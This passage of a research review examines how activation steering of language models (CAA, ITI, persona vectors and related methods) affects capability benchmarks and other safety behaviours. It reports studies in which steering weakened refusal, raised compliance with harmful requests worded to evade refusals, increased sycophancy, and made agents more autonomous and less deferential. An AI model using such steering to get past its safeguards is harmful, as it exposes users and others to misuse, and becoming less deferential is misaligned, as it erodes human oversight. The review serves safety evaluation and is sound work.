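Raj reran any answer that reached the length limit, this time allowing up to 4,096 tokens, but Llama 3.1 still failed to stop on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. A safety team would normally steer the other way, but these settings came from the same selection process as the rest. The protected benchmarks could not have shown this problem because none of them requires the model to finish an answer. Raj excluded these prompts before rating the answers, so the table doesn't count them as failures.

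### Passing three tests with one setting

A steering method has to change the target behaviour, preserve ability and keep working when prompts change. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested all three using one fixed steering strength for each method and model. They chose each strength on separate data, mainly for its effect on the target behaviour, whereas Raj's procedure limited strength according to the measured loss of ability.

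They compared CAA with three other ways of getting a vector from contrasting examples. The first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activation differences vary most, and the second is a variant of PCA. The third, which they call ITI after an earlier method, trains a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of activation and steers at right angles to the classifier's boundary. They added all four kinds of vector to the residual stream in the same way.

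Ding and colleagues used eight sets of behaviour questions and set a pass mark, or gate, for each requirement.

| Gate | What a method must do |
|---|---|
| Target effect | Give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, raise that probability by at least 0.15, raise accuracy by at least 5 points, and keep variation between questions low |
| Capability | Lose no more than 2 points on average across RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (language understanding) |
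| Robustness | Keep at least 80% of the target probability under the worst of six changes to the test |

The full set of gate results covers steering toward refusal with CAA and ITI on four models.

| Model | Method | Probability of the refusing answer, before and after | Change in capability, in points | Lowest share kept under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAA | 0.65 to 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% |
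| Llama 2 7B Chat | ITI | 0.65 to 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | CAA | 0.67 to 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | ITI | 0.67 to 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAA | 0.62 to 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ITI | 0.62 to 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42 to 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | ITI | 0.42 to 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% |

CAA passed the capability gate on all four models, while ITI failed it on all four. No setting passed the target-effect gate, and only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

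The two Llama 2 models give the most useful comparison because CAA and ITI raised the probability of the refusing answer to the same level. CAA left average capability almost unchanged, while ITI lowered it by 11 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. Steering can therefore increase refusal this much without a large loss of capability.

The ITI result applies only to the version that Ding and colleagues tested. The original method edits a small number of attention heads, which is different from adding one vector to the whole residual stream. Panickssery and colleagues say the original method has little effect on fluency.

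The average over four benchmarks also understates the largest loss. When ITI was used to steer Llama 2 7B toward refusal, the model lost 18 points on RACE, 13 on MMLU and 15 on OpenBookQA, but gained 1 on GLUE. The unsteered model had scored only 31% on GLUE, whose tasks mostly have two or three possible answers, so its score there probably had little room to fall. The average loss on the other three benchmarks was 15 points.

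PCA was worse still on this model, lowering RACE by 20 points and MMLU by 14 on average across all eight behaviours. When the target was refusal, it also reduced the probability of refusing from 0.65 to 0.60.

Small changes in these results may be noise. Llama 2 7B's unsteered score on RACE varies between 55% and 57% across the tests for different behaviours, although the model should be the same each time. Llama 2 13B's unsteered score on OpenBookQA varies between 44% and 47%. CAA's changes of 2 points or less therefore show only that its losses were small. The target-effect figures for corrigibility and hallucination in Llama 2 7B are identical for every method, which suggests a copying error. The refusal results are safer to use.

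### What broke under stress?

Ding and colleagues stress-tested steering in six ways, keeping its strength fixed. They told the model it was being evaluated, gave it a rule to follow, relabelled the options A and B as 1 and 2, translated the questions into Chinese, and encoded them in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits. They also rebuilt the vectors from only 10% of the examples.

Most of these changes had mixed effects. With CAA, telling Llama 2 13B that it was being evaluated raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.75 to 0.86. Rebuilding the vectors from a tenth of the examples made little difference for refusal. Base64 was the most damaging. With CAA, it lowered the probability of the refusing answer from 0.77 to 0.51 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.75 to 0.48 in Llama 2 13B, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

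The Base64 failures may have occurred because a model of this size can't read an encoded question, rather than because the steering stopped working. In that case, the model would choose at random with or without steering. The robustness gate can't distinguish between these explanations because it only compares the steered model under stress with the steered model under normal conditions. It would also need results for the unsteered model under stress.

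A method with a weak effect can also pass the robustness gate, because there is less of it to lose. Gemma 7B with CAA passed because its probability of choosing the refusing answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original value but less than half the time.

The stress tests measured only the target behaviour. An operator would also need to know whether a steered model loses more ability when a question is in Chinese or comes with unusual instructions.

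### How much do moral-concept vectors change?

Yu and colleagues also built vectors from the difference in average activations between two sets of scenarios, those about a moral concept, such as care, and others. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 points in any of the 11 models they checked, with vectors up to 20% as long as the residual stream. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and covered a wider range of sizes than those in the CAA studies above.

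The vectors did have the intended effect. When the researchers asked the models to rate moral statements from a standard questionnaire, the ratings changed almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concept. But the size of the effect varied widely. The reported slopes imply that steering at 20% would shift the ratings of the chat version of Mistral 7B by about half a point on the questionnaire's five-point scale, and those of the base version, which has no chat training, by less than 0.03 of a point.

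The same MMLU result therefore has different implications for the two versions. In the chat version, it suggests that an operator can noticeably change moral ratings with little loss of exam accuracy. In the base version, steering at that strength barely changed anything. Chat training had the opposite effect on the Qwen models, reducing their response to steering by a factor of about two to four.

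### Why are some reported losses so much larger than others?

Steering strength explains part of the gap. The original CAA paper tested MMLU at ±1, while Raj allowed strengths up to ±2 and found that stronger steering generally reduced ability more. But nominal strengths are hard to compare across methods. Ding and colleagues used 1 for CAA and 20 for ITI on most models, and the vectors also had different lengths.

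Ding and colleagues provide a better comparison for refusal steering in Llama 2 7B. They measured how far each method moved the activations at a fixed point in the model. CAA moved them by 0.9 on average and ITI by 59.4, about 64 times as far, for the same target effect. They suggest that ITI did more harm because its direction overlapped more with directions the model uses to answer capability questions. But the overlap was similar for both methods, at 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for CAA on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in how far they moved the activations seems a much more likely explanation.

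The number of steered tokens and the scoring method also matter. Raj began steering where the model starts its answer, so a written GSM8K solution had many more steered tokens than an MMLU answer letter. This probably explains some of the gap between a 3-point budget and a 10-point loss. It may also help explain why HellaSwag was so often the limiting benchmark, since its score depends on the probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate ending. Raj didn't vary the number of steered tokens, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from the greater difficulty of multi-step problems.

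The loss depends on the model, even with the same method and strength. PCA vectors at strength 20 lowered average MMLU accuracy by 14 points in Llama 2 7B but left it about the same in Llama 2 13B. The larger model may be more robust, or the same strength may be a smaller change relative to its residual stream.

CAA and feature clamping also differ in how much they increased refusals, which limits any comparison between them. O'Brien and colleagues used clamping to raise Phi-3 Mini's refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 91% in written answers, but its MMLU score fell by 10 points. On two-option questions, Panickssery and colleagues and Ding and colleagues found that CAA raised the probability of choosing a refusing answer by 4 to 16 points. In written answers, Panickssery and colleagues report an increase in refusal, but Raj found none on average across four models. CAA may still be less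 damaging, but showing that would require running the same capability tests with a CAA vector strong enough to raise written refusals by as much as clamping did.

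## What can get worse while the main scores hold?

Steering can reduce a model's recall of newly learned facts, make it more sycophantic or make it easier to misuse while its exam scores barely change. In Raj's results, for example, accuracy on word problems fell by about 10 points at settings chosen to keep three other benchmarks within three points of their unsteered scores. Most of the other documented cases involve behaviour that the usual capability benchmarks don't measure.

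### Newly learned facts

In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They built these vectors much as in CAA, but from written replies. An operator can use the vectors in two ways.

With run-time steering, the operator subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait while the finished model writes. With preventative steering, the operator adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Fine-tuning changes the weights to help the model reproduce the training text, so if that text shows the trait, the weights shift toward it. When the vector already supplies the trait, the weights shift less, and the model shows less of the trait once the vector is removed.

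*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compares the two methods on a model that is learning new facts. A model has little way to tell a true statement it has never seen from an invented one, so training on new facts might also teach it to state things it is unsure of. The researchers tested whether this happens.

1. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, and write 20 short question-and-answer conversations about each.
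2. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the conversations, with and without preventative steering against hallucination.
3. They asked about each fact in new words, and a judge model checked the answers.
4. They also ran MMLU and had the judge rate 200 other replies for hallucination, from 0 to 100.

The table compares the two methods at the strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20.

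| Model | Steering strength | New facts answered correctly | Effect of steering on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | About 6% | |
| Fine-tuned | None | 93% | |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | Little or none |
| Fine-tuned, then steered at run time | 2.0 | 37% | Substantial loss |

Preventative steering kept about 84% of what the model had gained from fine-tuning, and run-time steering kept about 36%. With 1,000 facts, even the smaller loss of 14 points is far too large to be chance. An evaluator who checked only MMLU would have missed this loss, because MMLU covers older knowledge. Run-time steering also lowered the MMLU score, so the evaluator would have seen a sign of trouble in that case.

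The two losses probably differ in kind. Preventative steering is off during the test, so the model must have learned the facts less well. Run-time steering doesn't change the weights, and the same model answers 93% of the questions when the steering is turned off. Some of the failures under run-time steering may be "I don't know" replies, which the scoring counts as failures even though they would harm users less than wrong answers.

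The researchers also tried preventative steering on ordinary medical data that doesn't encourage bad traits, and MMLU scores hardly changed. But they didn't test what the model had learned from that data, and the first experiment suggests that a loss would appear there.

Preventative steering may not always preserve MMLU scores either. Anthropic's original announcement described little or no loss of capability, but a reader objected that one of its graphs showed a loss. The reader estimated that in the "evil" trait experiment, steering at a strength of 1.0 lowered the trait score from about 90% to 50% but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to 50%, a loss of roughly a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. The follow-up used new facts and medical data, so we can't use its flat MMLU scores to judge the "evil" experiment.

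### Sycophancy, bias and moral judgement

Siu and colleagues built SteeringSafety to measure how steering one safety behaviour changes the others. The version published at the ICML 2026 conference uses 18 datasets and covers nine safety perspectives, grouped under seven headings in the main results. The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers compared five steering methods. CAA, PCA and LAT (a relative of PCA) add a vector to the activations. The other two, DIM and ACE, remove a concept instead. If d is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, DIM replaces each activation v with

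v′ = v − (v · d) d

so that nothing is left along d. ACE does the same and then restores the component to the level found in ordinary text.

Siu and colleagues steered the models toward less hallucination, less bias and less refusal, though a safety team would normally want more refusal. They left out steering toward more refusal because they expected it to make the model refuse everything, and they did not measure over-refusal.

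They summarise side effects with a figure they call entanglement:

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

The sum covers the n datasets that the steering was not meant to affect. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, the ordinary average change is 5 points but the entanglement is 10. The table gives the results in percentage points and omits a test of political views because neither direction counts as safer.

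| What changed | Steering toward less refusal | Steering toward less hallucination | Steering toward less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | Target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | Target |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
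| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning scores barely changed, while scores for social behaviours and moral judgement changed several times as much. Most of the changes were for the worse, with harmful shifts accounting for 84% of the total squared change. However, when the models refused less, their honesty and accuracy scores improved more than they worsened. The clearest social harms from reduced refusal were greater sycophancy and more attempts to keep the user talking. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76%.

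The averages understate the side effects of successful steering because they include methods that rarely succeeded. On the prompts used to choose settings, DIM and ACE got the models to answer 54% to 80% of harmful requests, while the other three never exceeded 7%. If those three caused no side effects, the social-behaviour figure for DIM and ACE would be roughly 20 points rather than 12.9. Under the same assumption, the reasoning figure would rise only to about 1.5.

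The smaller shifts on the social tests could be mostly noise. Each test has about 110 prompts, so if steering changed 10% of the verdicts at random, a score would typically move by 3 points. GPT-4o judged the replies, and Siu and colleagues advise treating its verdicts as trends rather than precise measurements.

Some side effects went in opposite directions in different models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Conditional steering against the same kind of hallucination made Llama more biased, worse at moral judgement and more willing to answer harmful requests. Steering Llama toward better moral judgement improved its morality score by up to 21.2%, but with CAA and ACE it also made the model more biased and more likely to invent facts.

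The stable reasoning scores come from ARC-Challenge and GPQA, where the model answers with one token, so they are weak evidence about longer reasoning. The researchers also limited side effects by filtering out disruptive settings. When they removed the filter for refusal and hallucination, total side effects often more than doubled.

### Long documents

Steering did little harm on LongBench v2, where Siu and colleagues gave the models 180 questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested 110 combinations of model, method and target, and no score moved by more than 6.1 points. The two largest changes, one up and one down, were in Llama 3.1 8B.

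Llama and Qwen2.5 1.5B both scored only 26.1% without steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so their results are weak evidence about lost ability. Qwen2.5 7B is a better test because it scored 36.1% without steering. Its score changed by at most 3.3 points, or six questions, and the average change over 30 settings was close to zero. This is encouraging for questions that need a single-letter answer after a long text, but a steered model might still do worse at writing a summary or report from such a text.

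Siu and colleagues suggest that steering has less effect on long texts because they differ so much from the short prompts used to build the vectors. If so, the intended effect may also be weaker, and an operator who steers against hallucination would get less protection on long documents.

### Resistance to misuse

Li and colleagues found that CAA vectors for behaviours with no obvious connection to refusal can make a model much easier or harder to misuse. They tested nine such vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The change was usually under 15 points for plainly worded requests and larger for requests worded to get around a refusal. It was also larger in the bigger Qwen models than in the smaller ones.

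Steering toward sycophancy generally weakened the model's resistance to misuse, as one might expect if it became more agreeable, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems strengthened it, which is harder to explain. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. Steering against coordination with other AIs is a sensible safety goal, but it may therefore make the model easier to misuse.

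The vectors also changed how often Qwen models refused harmless requests. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased this over-refusal, and steering toward self-awareness reduced it. O'Brien and colleagues found over-refusal when they amplified refusal itself, but an operator steering toward either of these other concepts would have had no reason to look for it.

Li and colleagues describe MMLU and TriviaQA scores as virtually unchanged, with differences typically below 5 points. But their detailed results, which cover three of the nine behaviours at the strongest setting in each direction, are less clear-cut.

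| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest change in MMLU | Largest change in TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Llama 2's main score fell by 3.6 to 8.5 points at every setting. Gemma scored below the 25% expected from guessing and got exactly the same score every time, which could happen if it always chose the same letter. Qwen2.5 7B started 20 points below the smaller 3B model, and its largest change was a 12-point gain. Steering probably changed the form of its answers, since it can't have added that much knowledge.

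Each of the four Qwen models has the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, with and without steering. This is odd for a test with written answers, so the steering may not have been active. The MMLU scores of the two largest models are more convincing because they changed by at most 3.2 points even though these models' resistance to misuse shifted most.

Li and colleagues traced the shifts to overlap between each vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A vector weakens resistance if it points partly against this direction and strengthens resistance if it points partly along it. In one set of tests, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model larger than 3B, though each model was tested with only nine vectors. Removing the overlapping part from a vector before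 using it shrank the shifts by only about 15% to 25%, so a single direction can't fully explain them. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions and that later layers may partly rebuild the removed part.

Overlap between steering vectors also predicts side effects poorly in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the effects, so an operator can't rule out a side effect just because two vectors point in different directions.

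### A better score for the wrong reason

A measure of steering's intended effect can also miss a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares how steering to reduce social bias affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The overall bias measure did not show this difference.

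Suppose a test offers a model three ways to continue a sentence: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. The bias score is the share of the model's relevant choices that fit the stereotype, so 50% is ideal.

| Choice | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 50% | 50% |
| Contradicts the stereotype | 30% | 45% |
| Irrelevant | 20% | 5% |
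| Bias score | 62.5% | 52.6% |

The score improves by 10 points, but the model chooses the stereotype as often as before. An evaluator can catch this by reporting all three rows instead of the score alone.

The paper calls the missing property intervention fidelity, meaning that an intervention changes the model as its designers intended. It hypothesizes that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that one vector affects more unrelated behaviours. The finding itself matters for safety work because operators mostly steer fine-tuned chat models.

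### Answers in the wrong format

*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. The researchers tested it at 10-degree steps around the full circle on shortened versions of standard benchmarks. Accuracy mostly held, but over a range of angles, smaller models did worse on every benchmark.

The exception was a short version of GSM8K. Steered models often reached the right number but didn't write it in the required form, so they scored much lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. A person reading the solution might not mind, but a program that expects the answer in a fixed place would fail, and software that uses language models often depends on such programs.

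### Coding and tool use

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether steering toward refusal, honesty or compassion changes a model's score on a programming benchmark as a side effect. The closest work is *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, which steers models in order to improve their code. It warns that reversing its safety vector could steer a model toward code with more security flaws. Steering vectors can therefore make code better or worse.

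There is more evidence on tool use, in which a model calls a program such as a search engine or calculator. Most of it comes from studies that steered tool use deliberately. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) moved the rate of tool calls in five models from near zero to near one, and the models still largely chose suitable tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) changed which tool a model called. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the intended tool for 56% to 78% of the tool pairs held back for testing, but it was less reliable with real software interfaces.

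Steering a model to make fewer tool calls can worsen its results. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) steered five models away from tools in three kinds of task. Results worsened more on questions about time and on tasks where the model had to work out what the user wanted than in mathematics. In the tasks about what users wanted, the steered models recovered far fewer of the details that users had left out. Steering toward more tool use didn't help either, and in most cases it lowered the quality of the results.

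A safety vector could cause the same trouble if it happened to make a model call fewer tools, and this would not show up on MMLU, which involves no tools. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It built vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user. The last two are plausible safety targets. Every vector mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, whatever trait it was meant to control.

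The paper measures each effect as the difference between the steered and unsteered average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. By that measure, the risk-calibration vector changed risk calibration by 0.40 and autonomy by 1.29, so an operator who used it to make an agent more careful could have ended up with one that acted more on its own. The vectors also changed which tools the model used. With the autonomy vector, the share of tool calls that ran code rose from 0% to 48%.

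### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and assigns 70% confidence to each answer, so its calibration error is zero. If steering raises that confidence to 95% without changing the number of correct answers, accuracy stays at 70% but the calibration error rises to 25 percentage points.

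Steering can move calibration by that much, because several studies have used it to improve calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's activations to estimate how likely it is to answer correctly, then steers its stated confidence toward that estimate. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) steers three models toward correct answers and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration.

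Stronger steering can worsen calibration even when it is meant to improve it. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), steering against overconfidence improved calibration up to a moderate strength, but beyond that calibration usually stopped improving or got worse.

None of these studies steered for another purpose and then checked calibration. Honesty steering, for example, might make a model admit doubt more often without making its doubts more accurate. Whether this happens seems to be unknown, but an evaluator could find out with little extra work by recording the model's confidence during an ordinary benchmark.

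### Long conversations

Damage can also build up over a conversation, because each new reply draws on a growing history of steered text.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B over 20 turns, using five concepts from AxBench, a general benchmark for steering. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the chosen concept fell from 36% in the first turn to 10% in the last, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, it fell only from 93% to 80%. The concepts weren't about safety, and CAA worked poorly from the start, so the figures don't apply directly to a well-tuned safety vector.

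Herbster and colleagues provide closer evidence from Llama 3.3 70B, which they steered to counter dishonest or dismissive behaviour. They measured the share of four-word sequences that recurred within a single reply. When they steered against dismissiveness at a fixed strength, this share rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. It rose less with a second method and stayed stable with a third, both of which moved the activations much less. When they steered against dishonesty, the share stayed below 5% with all three methods.

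An 18% repetition rate would be obvious to a user by the end of the conversation, but a test of only the first reply would have shown nothing unusual. The researchers also chose each method's settings for the 20-turn experiment from the first turn alone, so a setting that later led to repetition could still look like the best one.

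## Why does steering toward one concept affect unrelated abilities?

The damage that steering does to unrelated abilities has three main explanations. The steering vector may carry more than the intended concept and also change something the model uses for arithmetic (entanglement). The push may be large enough to move the activations to a state that no ordinary text produces, which later layers process wrongly (displacement). Or steering may be applied to inputs that needed no correction, such as a word problem the model would not have refused anyway (needless intervention).

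All three explanations can be true at once, because entanglement and displacement explain why steering harms performance at all, and needless intervention explains which inputs are affected.

### A refusal vector that overlaps with arithmetic

A simplified residual stream might contain only two numbers. The first is the model's tendency to refuse. The second determines whether later layers carry a one when adding two digits, which they do if it is above 2.0. On a harmless sum that needs no carrying, the stream is (1.0, 1.5).

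An ideal refusal vector would be (1, 0), but suppose the examples yield (0.96, 0.28) instead. At a steering strength of 5, the stream becomes

h′ = (1.0, 1.5) + 5 × (0.96, 0.28) = (5.8, 2.9)

The unwanted shift is the strength times the overlap, or 5 × 0.28 = 1.4. This shift pushes the second number past 2.0, so the model carries a one when it shouldn't and gets the sum wrong.

At a strength of −5, the second number falls to 0.1 and the answer to this sum is correct. But for a sum that does need carrying, the second number falls from 2.5 to 1.1 and the answer is wrong. Reversing the steering reverses the shift, though accuracy can drop in either direction. At a strength of 1, the shift is only 0.28, and neither answer changes.

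The residual stream in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so a random vector typically overlaps any given direction by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Adding that vector at strength 5 would move the arithmetic number by about 0.08.

A steering vector may affect unrelated abilities partly because it captures the wording and format of the examples used to build it. Braun used seven types of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so part of each vector probably reflects how its examples were written. Braun didn't test whether that part harms other abilities.

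### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Random vector of equal length | Reversed steering | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Little effect on any particular ability or behaviour | Unwanted shifts reverse, though accuracy may still fall | Small shifts, which can help or harm |
| Displacement | Damage similar to that from a concept vector | Damage in both directions | Little or no damage, and no gains |
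| Needless intervention | Neutral inputs still get a push | Neutral inputs still get a push | A smaller push, but on every input |

The needless intervention explanation makes vague predictions because it doesn't specify what steering does to the model. Its clearest prediction is that the damage to performance on neutral inputs will disappear if the operator stops steering the model on those inputs.

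### Do steered activations leave the range of ordinary text?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce. There are only as many unsteered activations as possible prompts, so they form separate points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points will almost certainly move it into a gap between them. The proof covers both random vectors and vectors built from contrasting examples.

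Another test, on three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position. The algorithm worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on activations steered away from refusal or toward an "evil" persona.

This result supports only part of the displacement explanation. The theorem holds for a push of any size, including one far too small to do harm, so unreachability alone can't explain the damage. Distance from ordinary activations presumably matters, but Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. In their tests, the ordinary activations nearest to the steered ones usually still belonged to the original prompt, even under strong steering.

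*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that the effects of steering depend on the path along which the activations are moved. The paper fits a curved surface, or manifold, to the model's ordinary activations on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along that surface produced outputs much like the model's normal ones, while steering in a straight line produced outputs far from normal. The experiment examines the concept being steered and doesn't measure damage to unrelated abilities.

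*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the damage grows with steering strength in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used pairs of acceptable answers, one showing a concept and the other showing its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures the model's preference. Their sum measures what the paper calls utility, because both answers become less likely if the model starts to write gibberish.

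Utility generally peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions. The researchers explain the fall with a "validity" factor, which for positive strengths is

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊]^(−p₊)

Here m is the steering strength, m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation comes closest to ordinary ones, and L₊ and p₊ set how fast validity decays. With the invented values m₊ = 0, L₊ = 100 and p₊ = 1, validity barely drops at a strength of 2, to 0.96, but falls to 0.50 at 10 and 0.20 at 20.

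Curves of this form accounted for at least 96% of the variation in utility in every case. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure how far the activations were from ordinary ones, and they assumed that the steering vector doesn't overlap with whatever direction supports utility. The curve also has several adjustable parameters. An entangled vector could produce a similar peak, just as the refusal vector in the arithmetic example causes errors in both directions.

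### The side effects of steering 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on entanglement. It measures how steering each of 67 behaviours changes the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours range from empathy and humour to writing secure code and refusing risky requests.

1. They built a vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts.
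2. They kept the vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.
3. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, including coding requests, complaints from upset users and borderline harmful questions, and took four answers each time. They excluded strengths that made the text degenerate.
4. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
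5. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope shows how much steering one behaviour changes the other.

These slopes form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each model required about 128,000 answers.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. For instance, steering Gemma 3 4B toward writing more secure code raised its score for initiative, or offering unrequested suggestions, by 0.92 points. Many of the side effects followed one pattern, which explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix of steering effects. This pattern ranged from short answers to answers with more explanations, examples and suggestions. Steering for an unrelated trait may therefore also change how much a model writes.

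Three results favour entanglement over displacement as the cause of these changes in behaviour. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though the researchers checked only six combinations. Steering could increase or decrease a behaviour, depending on the vector. Most of the side effects were also roughly linear, growing in proportion to steering strength and reversing when the steering direction did. However, the researchers excluded degenerate text, which removed the strong settings at which displacement would matter most.

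### Why doesn't similarity between vectors predict the side effects?

Entanglement seems to involve more than overlap between steering vectors, because comparing the vectors predicts side effects poorly. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

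Raj found a similarly weak relationship among the seven CAA behaviours in four models, including Qwen2.5 7B. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the effect of one behaviour's vector on another was 0.29. For absolute values it was 0.04, so a larger overlap didn't mean a larger side effect. The depth at which the vector was added mattered more. Even though the vector was always 20% as long as the residual stream, side effects were at least twice as large about 42% of the way through the layers as at the other six depths, so the vector's relative size alone can't explain them.

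Cosine similarity also can't explain why side effects depend on which of two behaviours the operator steers. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction whichever behaviour is steered. But in Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

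The arithmetic example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the later layers transform any push by the matrix

W = [ 1.0  −0.2 ]
    [ 0.3   1.0 ]

A pure refusal push, (1, 0), becomes (1.0, 0.3), which raises the arithmetic number. A pure arithmetic push, (0, 1), becomes (−0.2, 1.0), which lowers refusal. The two vectors start with a cosine similarity of zero, but each affects the other's behaviour.

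The paper's forecasting method estimates such a matrix from ordinary text. The researchers recorded activations at the steered layer and four or five layers later, then fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. For each behaviour, they also trained a probe, which is a direction r in the later layer that indicates how strongly an answer shows that behaviour. The dot product of Wv and r gives the predicted effect on that behaviour of steering with vector v. The method needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model.

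It predicts side effects better than raw cosine similarity does, but is far from exact. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect method to about 0.79 to 0.91. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted the direction, increase or decrease, of 68% to 78%. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. The method also predicts the size of a side effect less accurately than a simple average of how easily each behaviour changes, but an operator can only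 get that average by running many steering experiments first.

### Predicting which SAE features will steer cleanly

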